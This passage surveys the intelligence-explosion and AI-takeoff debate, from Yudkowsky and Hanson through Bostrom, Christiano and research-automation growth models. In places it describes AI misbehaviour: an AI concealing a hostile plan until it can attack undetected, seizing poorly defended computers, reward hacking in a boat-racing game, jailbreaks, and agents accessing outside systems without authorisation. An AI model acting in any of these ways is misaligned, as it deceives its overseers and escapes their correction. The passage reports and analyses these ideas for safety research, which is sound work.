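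How much a delay matters depends on its cause. Yudkowsky imagined Moore's law stalling from 2020 to 2030 while engineers looked for a breakthrough. Suppose the engineers are themselves software, running at human speed on 2008 hardware. By the time they reach 2020 hardware, their speed has doubled eight times, so they think 256 times as fast. Ten years of fruitless work then take them about two weeks.

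A delay in the physical world is much more serious. Suppose that building and testing take three of the original eighteen months and do not speed up. The doublings then take 18, 10.5, 6.75 months and so on, but never less than three. A thousandfold gain takes five years instead of three, and the next takes another two and a half years instead of about a day. Yudkowsky had ruled this out by assuming that robots and sensors would improve as quickly as the chips. If they did not, he wrote, the equation should use their rate of progress.

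Even without such delays, closing the loop does not always cause an explosion. Whether it does depends on how progress behaves when human engineers work at a constant pace. In every row of this table except the first, each gain equals the starting speed of the chips. During each step, the software engineers work at the speed they had when it began.

| Time human engineers need | Time engineers need when they run on the chips | Result |
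|---|---|---|
| 18 months for every doubling | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 … months | Increasing returns |
| 18 months for every gain | 18, 9, 6, 4.5 … months | Exponential growth |
| 1.5, 15, 150 … years for successive gains | 1.5, 7.5, 50 … years | Progress still slows |

In a reply to the post, Hanson asked whether adding a recursion meant adding one more power in the growth equation, and said it was an open question which AIs would do that. Yudkowsky was not sure what he meant, but Hanson's description fits this example exactly. If progress under constant human effort follows the equation with some exponent, letting the AI improve itself raises that exponent by one.

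The example also wrongly assumes that human effort was constant. Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips. Suppose speed doubled every two years while research effort doubled every four. Each doubling of speed would have taken about 1.4 times as much work as the one before. Engineers running on the chips would work twice as fast after each doubling, so their doublings would still get shorter. Their doublings would all take the same time if research effort had doubled every two years, and would get longer if it had doubled every year.

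Hanson's 1998 question could therefore be answered with data. Self-improvement by faster researchers brings increasing returns if past progress was faster than the growth in effort behind it. Yudkowsky thought this was true of chips, because operations per second had grown faster than Intel's spending. Researchers have since tried to make the same comparison for AI software.

Hanson also complained that the model was extremely stark and left out what even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that it was unrealistic and thought it missed the most important part, because its engineers become faster but never more intelligent.

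### One winner or many

If everyone's machines improve together, a very fast takeoff need not leave one machine in charge. In the debate, Hanson said the best competitor tends to get further ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The gap tends to be smaller when competitors copy one another, buy from one another or share standards. Life on Earth today shows no trace of any rival form, so he thought the first great transition had been extremely unequal. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information becoming harder to keep secret.

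Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a condition, how quickly a competitor can use its output to make its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also suggested that an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs, so the first to do this would shut out the rest.

Fast growth makes any given lead more valuable. When the economy doubles every fifteen years, a group one year ahead of the rest has a lead of about 5 percent. If it doubled every month, a one-year lead would put the group ahead by a factor of about 4,000. Hanson's picture of shared growth therefore requires information to spread faster as growth speeds up. That seems possible, since AIs could copy software as quickly as they could write it, but a project that expected to take over the world would have a strong reason to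 prevent such copying.

In a local explosion, where one project outruns everyone else, a single machine's goals determine nearly everything. No rival can restrain it, and nobody gets a second attempt. Step 5 of the argument applies fully in this case. A distributed explosion leaves more room for error, because a machine with bad goals would face many others of similar ability, along with any laws and customers that still mattered. Designers could also study one machine's failure and repair the others.

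AI would still need to be friendly even if progress were spread across many projects. If projects copied each other's designs, this would keep any one of them from winning, but it could also spread the same mistake to all of them. People who could not speed up would control a shrinking share of the economy, and after it had doubled enough times, their safety would depend on how the machines as a group treated them.

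Hanson at first wrote "unfriendly" where he meant that one competitor would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could be far more powerful than anyone else and still be friendly, if its goals were good. Hanson changed the wording, and Yudkowsky then agreed that the conditions on the list affected how much and how soon people needed to worry about friendliness.

### What exactly would grow?

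The academic papers that followed claimed less than Good had. Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011) set out to identify the assumptions that would make an explosion plausible and the evidence for each. It considered systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole, a stricter standard than Good's comparison with any one man. Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) argued that if people created human-level AI, there was "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow, whereas Good had written "unquestionably".

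Chalmers had already divided the argument into three premises in 2010: there will be AI of at least average human intelligence; people or machines will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human; and a chain of successors will soon amplify it to superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step, though he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. "Soon" could mean decades, so his conclusion is compatible with a soft takeoff.

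The last premise rests on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold for only 49 generations if superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. That is still a strong claim, because nobody has seen even one such generation. The thesis would become more plausible if the first few generations of machine-designed machines brought equal percentage gains, and less plausible if those gains shrank.

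In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. He was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he had suggested was the most promising target for opponents.

The thesis also doesn't cover how long each generation takes. Chalmers turned to faster hardware to explain the timing. In one of his examples, machines take two years of their own time to produce successors that are twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. This adds a gain in intelligence to Solomonoff's toy model. After ten generations, just under four years from the start, the machines are about a thousand times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so most of what people would see in those years is a speed explosion.

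Hutter, a computer scientist who worked on the mathematical theory of intelligence, asked whether such an explosion would count as an explosion of intelligence. He imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the virtual world speed up. For a while they can record what the minds do and study it in slow motion, but eventually they can't keep up, and the activity may look like random noise. Hutter wrote that if neither group observes intelligence exploding, it is unclear in what sense it has exploded.

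When only the mind speeds up, however, it has more time to think about each thing it observes. Its decisions should therefore improve, though there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking about little information. This is the relevant case for Vinge's prisoner and for any machine that deals with people.

Hutter also asked whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Legg had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it on a scale from zero to one. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer can run, is at the top of the scale. On this measure, intelligence cannot grow without limit. He compared this with noughts and crosses, where no amount of speed improves on perfect play.

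An upper limit on intelligence could be just above human level or far above it. If people are close to the limit, machines with vastly more computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so. Hutter doubted that people are so close but could not rule it out. He added that a tiny advantage on the intelligence scale might decide who wins, as a fraction of a second does in a race. The gap between human and best possible performance on practical problems is therefore useful evidence where it can be measured.

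For people outside the software society, how many resources the machines use may matter more than whether their growth counts as an intelligence explosion. Hutter thought the society would be interesting to watch if it grew by making better use of a fixed amount of matter. But if it grows by turning more and more matter into computers, people compete with it for resources and lose. That danger requires machines that expand quickly and do not care about people, whether or not their intelligence explodes.

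### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to state the disagreement in terms that both sides could use. They disagreed about what he called the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system can improve after it has used its intellectual work to get better at intellectual work, through more computing power, faster hardware or better methods. He described three answers.

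In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. If investing w units of work yields only the natural logarithm of w, reinvesting the gain hardly helps. When w is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908, and endless reinvestment raises it to only 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", AI adds to a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description as fair. In an "intelligence explosion", a single system gets large returns by improving its own software or renting more computers, without waiting for new factories.

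He gave an economic reason to expect an AI to begin with its software. An investment that returns a tenth of a percent every hour, with the proceeds reinvested, returns more than 6,000 times the stake by the end of a year, far more than one that returns a hundred times the stake after a year. The arithmetic is correct, but it favours software only if small improvements keep coming at that rate for thousands of hours, which is the claim in dispute.

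Yudkowsky collected mixed evidence. In chess, exponentially more computing power brings only a steady rise in playing strength, which suggests diminishing returns. But Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 on a machine with roughly a fifth of the computing power. This shows that better methods can still bring large gains after hardware has greatly improved. However, human programmers found those methods, and nothing in the record shows that a chess program could have.

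The evidence from science gives less support for an intelligence explosion. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years. Yet by one estimate, American productivity growth from better technology and methods fell from 0.75 percent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 percent afterwards. Yudkowsky suspected that science had become crowded, so that each new researcher diluted the contributions of the others. He also mentioned a less cynical explanation, that later discoveries are harder.

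The two explanations, crowding among researchers and harder problems, lead to different forecasts for AI. A single mind that becomes more intelligent could avoid the crowding but would still face the harder problems. Historians could test the explanations by finding fields where the number of researchers stayed the same for decades and checking whether discoveries slowed anyway.

Yudkowsky thought the way people invested in intelligence mattered as much as the amount. He ranked adding minds lowest, making minds larger or faster higher, and designing better minds highest. He argued that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. Hanson's models of an economy of brain emulations dealt mostly with adding minds, so Yudkowsky expected their growth forecasts to be too low. Hanson answered that every model leaves out important things, so leaving something out did not mean he thought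 it negligible.

Yudkowsky still considered the explosion the most likely of the three outcomes, but he presented the size of the returns as an open problem. He proposed that each side write down the growth curves it believed in, so that people could reject any that did not fit the past. Anyone who thought difficulty rises exponentially would have to explain why human evolution did not slow down more, while anyone who expected explosive returns would have to explain why science has not sped up more.

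### Bostrom's fraction

Bostrom reduced the question to a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, explains it:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how difficult the system is to improve. At first the developers supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom expected a crossover point after which the system would contribute more to its own improvement than the developers did. Optimisation power would then grow with the system's ability, and progress could become very rapid.

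Crossing that point is not enough for increasing returns. Suppose the system supplies effort in proportion to its capability. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth after the crossover is exponential. If recalcitrance halves whenever capability doubles, the growth equation applies with p = 2, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance doubles whenever capability does, capability rises by the same amount each year. The fraction lets people investigate effort and recalcitrance separately, but it is useful only if they can measure recalcitrance independently. If they infer it from the speed of progress, the formula will fit any outcome.

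The researcher Katja Grace looked for such evidence, using funding as a measure of effort. According to Brundage, she found surprisingly little sign that technologies with more funding progressed faster. That counts against a simple link between effort and progress, although money is a poor measure of the effort a superhuman designer would supply. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted the other term in the fraction. He suggested that machines and people might both meet a wall of exponentially growing complexity. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

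Bostrom wrote that a slow takeoff could not be ruled out, but he thought that human ability covers a narrow range. Following Yudkowsky, he suggested that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is smaller than that between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, even steady progress would carry a machine through the human range quickly, and people might have little warning.

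One project could then control the future if it gained what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve its goals across the whole world. Whether it could gain one depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead over its rivals. If the leader is three months ahead and its takeoff lasts a week, the others have no chance to respond. If the takeoff lasts ten years, they have most of that time to copy its work, and governments have time to intervene.

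Hanson was still unconvinced in 2014. He regarded intelligence as a name for having many good mental tools, so he thought there was no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. This objection to Bostrom's position would be weaker if a few general changes made systems better at almost everything, and stronger if each ability needed its own long series of improvements from many different groups.

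## Since 2016: arguments for early safety work that do not need an explosion

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a machine that nobody could test. But programs that learn from data were improving quickly by then, and the researchers who built them could see goals go wrong in practice. Some of them began to use that evidence to argue for safety work, without relying on an intelligence explosion.

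### Faults in machines people can test

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

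"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess or switch off its own camera. Its owner can check only a little of its work, so it may have to guess which objects on the floor are rubbish. It might touch a wet mop to an electrical socket while experimenting, and habits it learned in a factory could be dangerous in an office.

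Some of these faults are small versions of the problem Wiener warned about in 1960, putting the wrong purpose into a machine, that researchers could study by experiment. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described a real case from a boat-racing video game. Their program earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

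The boat example supports step 4 of the original argument, that a machine's goals will not be good by default. It does not show that anyone must solve the problem in advance, because the researchers saw what had happened and could change the reward. Anyone arguing for solving it early also has to explain why some later mistake would be harder to undo.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*, said he expected a slow takeoff. By his test, a takeoff would be slow if world output doubled over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the time, output was growing by 3 or 4 percent a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year.

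A takeoff can pass this test and still be an intelligence explosion. Suppose output follows the growth equation with p = 2 and the equation diverges in 2050. Output then doubles between 2042 and 2046, and first doubles within a single year between 2048 and 2049. Christiano thought such smoothly accelerating growth was quite possible, but he doubted that it would begin suddenly in a world that still looked much like 2018.

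Christiano's basic reason was that a worse version of something is easier to build, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. Before anyone has an AI that can make the economy grow by 100 percent a year, someone will probably have one that can make it grow by 50 percent. He expected the two to arrive years apart, not months or decades. The profit motive strengthens the argument. If a project can raise enough money to build an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that would transform the world, and made huge profits. He thought this reasoning had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

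Christiano considered the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees have similar brains but cannot do science, so an AI just below human level might also be nearly useless, and a small improvement could then make it far more useful. He replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for leaving descendants, not for being useful, and that the power of human societies was almost a side effect. Developers do select AI for usefulness, so he expected its usefulness to rise more evenly.

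In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo criticised Christiano's reply but moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. One weakness is that developers can select only for what they can measure, so an important ability that doesn't show up in their tests could still arrive as suddenly as it did in human evolution. Ngo also thought that settling the dispute would change little about safety work, because even the takeoff Christiano expects is much faster than most people expect.

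A slow takeoff does reduce how much designers must get right in advance. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. Now, when someone finds a jailbreak, developers can fix it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to find every weakness before release, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify. The textbook also distinguishes speed from continuity. Progress could be fast but smooth, which would give people warning signs but little time to act on them.

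Christiano's view still gave people reason to prepare, because he expected AI to have large effects earlier, so that people would have to make decisions about powerful systems while the world was already changing fast. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The bridge-builder's caution of 2001 would justify some preparation even at 1 percent.

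### Yudkowsky answers, and the two look for a bet

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds* and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. He rejected the economic test itself. In his main scenario, the world economy grows at about 5 percent a year until everybody dies within seconds. He thought the main limit on growth was regulation, not a lack of cleverness. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, and nearly all the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, but a dangerous AI would not wait for permission.

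Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system has a slightly weaker predecessor, but he denied that the predecessor must have a slightly smaller effect or appear years earlier. He pointed out that Fermi's nuclear pile was almost critical just an hour before it became critical. Similarly, the year before Bitcoin, there was no currency that had 95 percent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

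His argument about concealment bears most directly on safety. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of a hostile plan from its operators would probably be caught, so it would have reason to do nothing until it was sure of hiding everything. Its operators would then see years of good behavior followed by an attack, even if its ability to hide had improved smoothly. The argument assumes that the weaker AI judges its own chances well. If weaker systems tend to overestimate themselves, some will try too early and give people a warning.

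Their answers to several other arguments for a sudden jump show how differently they read the same facts:

| Possible cause of a jump | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| One missing insight | Uncommon in the history of technology, and AI has depended little on single insights | It happened with fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the Go program AlphaGo |
| An AI becomes general enough to learn anything | Designers will add generality as soon as it is useful, so the first general AIs will be weak | Perhaps, but someone may then give a weak one a hundred times more computing power |
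| Powerful AI spreads quickly | AI of intermediate power will spread at an intermediate speed | Laws and institutions cause most delays, and will delay the intermediate AI too |
| Self-improvement | AI that is mediocre at it will come before AI that is great at it | Possibly only a month or an hour before |

Yudkowsky again compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, which he said behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. That is true in the long run, but if each round of improvement is slow, people might have a long time to notice the change.

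Christiano suggested watching for the moment when AI makes people and machines together twice as good at AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He thought machines would overtake human researchers when the two were contributing about equally, and he saw no reason why this would happen only once machines could double their abilities in ten seconds. He thought a hard takeoff was possible if people refused to use AI in research for a long time and then suddenly began.

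Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure "progress in AI" well enough to draw this curve. He also thought the fatal system might be an odd prototype at the edge of the field. Companies were already spending billions on software when a team of about fifteen people built AlphaGo, but that spending did not make AlphaGo's arrival gradual.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would start with modest revenue and perhaps double it every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. They came closest to a bet on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in one year before any catastrophe, which Christiano thought very likely. Yudkowsky did not rule it out, though he said it would look like the beginning of Christiano's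 story. Yudkowsky's view allowed almost anything to happen before the catastrophe, so earlier events could give it little support, and Christiano was right to complain about that.

Christiano also made predictions that could turn out wrong. He expected competitors to erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, and Nvidia to fall behind other companies that stood to gain from AI. Five years later, Nvidia still dominated the market. One company's success is weak evidence about takeoff, but it counts against the assumption that heavy investment quickly erases a leader's advantage.

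Yudkowsky also said he could imagine AI arriving through many small, well-funded steps, as Christiano expected, and that he thought everybody would still die if it did. So by 2021 his pessimism no longer depended entirely on the kind of takeoff he had defended for 25 years.

### Reviewers separate the arguments

Others had already noticed that people who worried about AI no longer gave the same reasons. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that Bostrom had concentrated on alignment (the problem of giving a machine the right goals), assumed a sudden jump in capability, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. Adamczewski traced three other claims in Bostrom's book to the assumed jump: that one AI could gain a decisive advantage, that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a machine might behave well while it was weak and turn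 on people once it was strong.

Christiano and Katja Grace had stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capability but were still concerned about alignment. They argued that if companies spread badly aligned AIs through the economy, human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski thought these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones and rarely identified an existential danger. He wanted people to say which argument actually motivated them.

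One reader of Adamczewski replied that the worry about arms races also depends on sudden growth, because states race when they expect the winner to gain a large advantage. But a race can begin if states merely believe such growth is coming. Yudkowsky's concealment argument is another reply, since it describes how a machine could turn on people without any jump in its abilities. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* says that a takeover without a step change in anything is possible but seems less likely.

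Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made a broader criticism in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He called the classic picture the "brain in a box", an AI with a full range of abilities that appears in a world otherwise much like the present one. He thought gradual progress was more likely. He also objected to how people used the orthogonality thesis. Even if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, he argued, that does not show which combinations engineers will produce, because they give a system its abilities and its goals in the same process. Nobody will buy a cleaning robot that smashes vases, so its makers have to teach it to care about vases and can't get far by working on its abilities alone.

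Commercial pressure removes the faults that customers notice but can leave those that appear only in situations nobody has tried, as in the example of the camouflaged tanks. Garfinkel's point is still a reason to think that gross errors like the galaxy of smiling faces are less likely. Even so, he thought safety work deserved more money than it was getting.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen, which he called the singularity hypothesis. He argued that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gave several reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow: good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest part, growth needs physical resources, and adding computing power tends to bring less than proportional gains in intelligence.

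As evidence that ideas get harder to find, Thorstad cited an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over about twenty doublings, so each needed roughly 15 percent more work than the one before. Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers, who run on their own chips, would work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling would take only about 58 percent as long as the last. The same data can therefore support increasing returns once the researchers are machines. This reply doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the slowest part of the process, because someone would still have to build the factories.

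Even if Thorstad is completely right, much of the danger remains. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, calls self-improvement just one of many paths to catastrophe. An AI that never improved itself might still hack computers, deceive people for its own ends or control weapons, and people could use it for bioterrorism. Salib compares the possible scale to nuclear war or pandemics. Giving the AI better goals helps with only some of these cases, and an AI that faithfully does what its user wants makes things worse when the user intends harm.

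### One try, with or without self-improvement

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with this episode, which shows how far Yudkowsky had moved from his hopes of 2001. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the construction of superhuman AI altogether.

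In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) reads the book as repeating Good and Bostrom's argument that an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to fatal misalignment. He objects that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by November 2025, sixty years after Good's paper. Experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had designed every major advance of the previous few years. He also points out that yearly spending on AI research grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

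The MMLU figures are poor evidence of diminishing returns, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100 percent. El Louadi's claim about who had designed the advances was better supported, though AI has since taken over a measurable part of AI research.

He is only partly right about the book. Yudkowsky and Soares do expect that AI could speed up the creation of better AI. But in their central argument, they divide history into the time before an AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can experiment only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. They compare the task with launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repair. In their illustrative story, an AI called Sable becomes dangerous during one long run on an enormous number of chips. Self-improvement could lead from the first period to the second, but so could a larger training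 run or an ordinary discovery by human researchers.

Their argument therefore depends much more on having only one try than on an explosion. Critics can still object that if a machine just after the crossing differs little from one just before it, most lessons from the last safe machine should apply to the first unsafe one. Yudkowsky answers that the machine's situation changes even if the machine hardly does, because for the first time an attempt to take control would succeed.

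Suppose an AI design contains a hundred flaws that could be fatal, and 98 of them would appear in machines weak enough to correct. A slow takeoff could give designers time to find all 98, while a fast one might not. Extra years would not help with the other two unless someone found a way to predict or provoke them in advance. Christiano's case for optimism is strongest if the number of flaws that stay hidden in weak machines is zero or close to it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the number is higher than that. Experiments on weak machines cannot show directly who is right.

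### Control as a permanent job

A different response to the same danger is to stop looking for a permanent solution. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, separate "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. Getting current AIs to follow instructions is a tame problem, while steering a population of rapidly changing AIs as they improve one another is a wicked one. Hendrycks and his coauthors want safeguards that develop along with the AIs, and people who keep testing for unforeseen dangers.

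This is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's 2001 rule that the first superhuman version must contain no unrecoverable errors. Hendrycks and colleagues still take an explosion seriously. They expect that AIs may at some stage do AI research in a fast loop, which they call an intelligence recursion. They treat it as something to manage while it happens, which assumes that people will still be able to follow and correct it.

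*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on rival states to stop a reckless project from outrunning such control. If one country tries to use AI to dominate others, its rivals can sabotage the project through anything from quiet interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state has reason to act because it is in danger whether its rival loses or keeps control of the AI.

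The threat of sabotage could lengthen a takeoff, which would give continual control more time to work. The threat works only if projects are large enough to see and slow enough to interrupt. The small team Yudkowsky envisaged in 1999, whose seed AI takes off in a week, would escape it. A project that needs huge data centres would be vulnerable unless it moved faster than foreign intelligence services could understand it. Sabotage could also start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

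During 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation on several occasions, although no intelligence explosion had occurred. In step 3, people lose the ability to contain or correct a machine after it has far surpassed them. Here containment failed earlier, with machines that were not superhuman in general, which counts against Chalmers's hope that people could at first study machines near human level in isolation. The developers could still correct the agents by stopping them and changing their training. Containment is therefore a weaker protection than even some cautious writers expected, and for now people depend more on noticing trouble and being able to undo it.

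### Dropping the steps one at a time

These arguments make it possible to remove each step of the original case and see whether designers must still get a machine's goals right first.

The argument still needs some form of step 4, but it can be much weaker than the early writers' version. A 10 percent chance that a machine nobody can correct will have bad goals is enough reason to work on the problem beforehand, and neither Garfinkel's objection nor any hope of moral convergence reduces that chance to zero.

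The argument also still needs step 3, at least the part about correction. The events of 2026 showed that losing containment alone is not sufficient for the conclusion. But step 3 does not require superintelligence. People can lose the ability to correct machines by coming to depend on them, which is the gradual danger that concerned Christiano and Grace.

The argument for early safety work does not need step 1, self-improvement. Human researchers might build an uncontrollable machine through ordinary work, one version after another, and its goals would matter just as much as if it had designed itself. But without self-improvement, a small group with a clever program has little chance of deciding the future, which removes the Singularity Institute's reason for building the machine itself.

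Step 2 is harder to judge. If the climb is slow and the flaws of strong machines show up first in weak ones, safety work should still begin early, because research takes time and companies are already using AI, but nobody has to finish it before the climb starts. If some fatal flaws stay hidden until correction is impossible, designers again have to prevent those flaws in advance, however slow the climb. Their deadline is then the loss of control instead of the first self-improvement, and they have to meet it without knowing exactly when it will come.

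## Since 2023: how much AI has sped up AI research

The early writers could argue about the speed of self-improvement only by analogy with evolution, chips or nuclear piles. Since 2023, researchers have used data to estimate whether returns would increase once AI does the research, and AI companies have begun to measure how much of that research AI already does. Some estimates are above the threshold for an explosion and others are below it. The measurements show AI quickly taking over research work, but by September 2026 they did not show a lasting doubling of the pace of progress.

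### The returns to software research

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that covered all the inputs to AI progress, including chip research and growing spending on computing power. It also let AI take over research work gradually, as Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Later models are narrower. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, separate three feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. Only the software loop can run without new hardware. Recent work concentrates on it because many sceptics expected an intelligence explosion to stall until new factories were built.

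The economists' version starts from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the general pace. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β, called r, is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually quadruples software efficiency.

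While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers, but once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Ord shows that Jones's equation then becomes the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Returns increase if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1.

Suppose that r is 2, with λ = 1 and β = ½, and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. Because the easiest ideas are found first, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the workforce, so the first four take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and a thousandfold gain, which is about ten doublings, takes about 20 months. If r is 1, the work required doubles along with the workforce, so every doubling takes six months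 and the same gain takes five years. If r is two-thirds, each doubling takes 2.83 times as much work as the last, and the gain takes 37 years.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, which is the comparison needed to answer Hanson's 1998 question. Using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, they found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown. In their model, fully automated research would then keep accelerating, and might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months on the same hardware.

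Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates were above the threshold of 1 in all three fields, but were too uncertain to rule out values below it.

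They also gave two reasons for caution about such figures. First, ideas spread between fields, so a count of papers on language misses some of the effort behind language models. For example, these models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. Second, the estimates assume that software efficiency improved steadily, but the records are too sparse to show whether it did.

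In a second attempt, Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as they estimated from its share of spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They estimated that software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year. These figures put r at about 0.96, just under the threshold. The calculation omits the academic research that OpenAI drew on, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

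### Too many researchers for the computers

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use the same scarce chips. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest model of this, doubling the researchers while computing power stays fixed raises effective research effort by only 26 percent. In the example with r = 2, each doubling of efficiency still takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but effort now grows only 1.26 times, so each doubling takes longer. The first four take 6, 6.7, 7.6 and 8.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes nearly nine years instead of 20 months.

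Ho and Whitfill divide r by three, so a feedback loop that seemed explosive with r above 1 now needs an r above 3 before the adjustment. All of their central estimates fall below this threshold.

The shortage of computing power could be even more severe. Their formula lets enough researchers make up for any lack of computing power, though each extra researcher helps less. If the two are stricter complements, adding researchers eventually achieves nothing. A commenter on Eth and Davidson's report suggested starting from an estimate of how well capital and labour can replace each other, an elasticity of 0.45 to 0.87. With computing power fixed and responsible for two-thirds of the initial effort, even an unlimited number of researchers would then multiply research effort by only 1.4 at an elasticity of 0.45 and by about 15 at 0.87. A fifteenfold speed-up would still be enormous, but it would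 be a one-time gain, not a runaway process.

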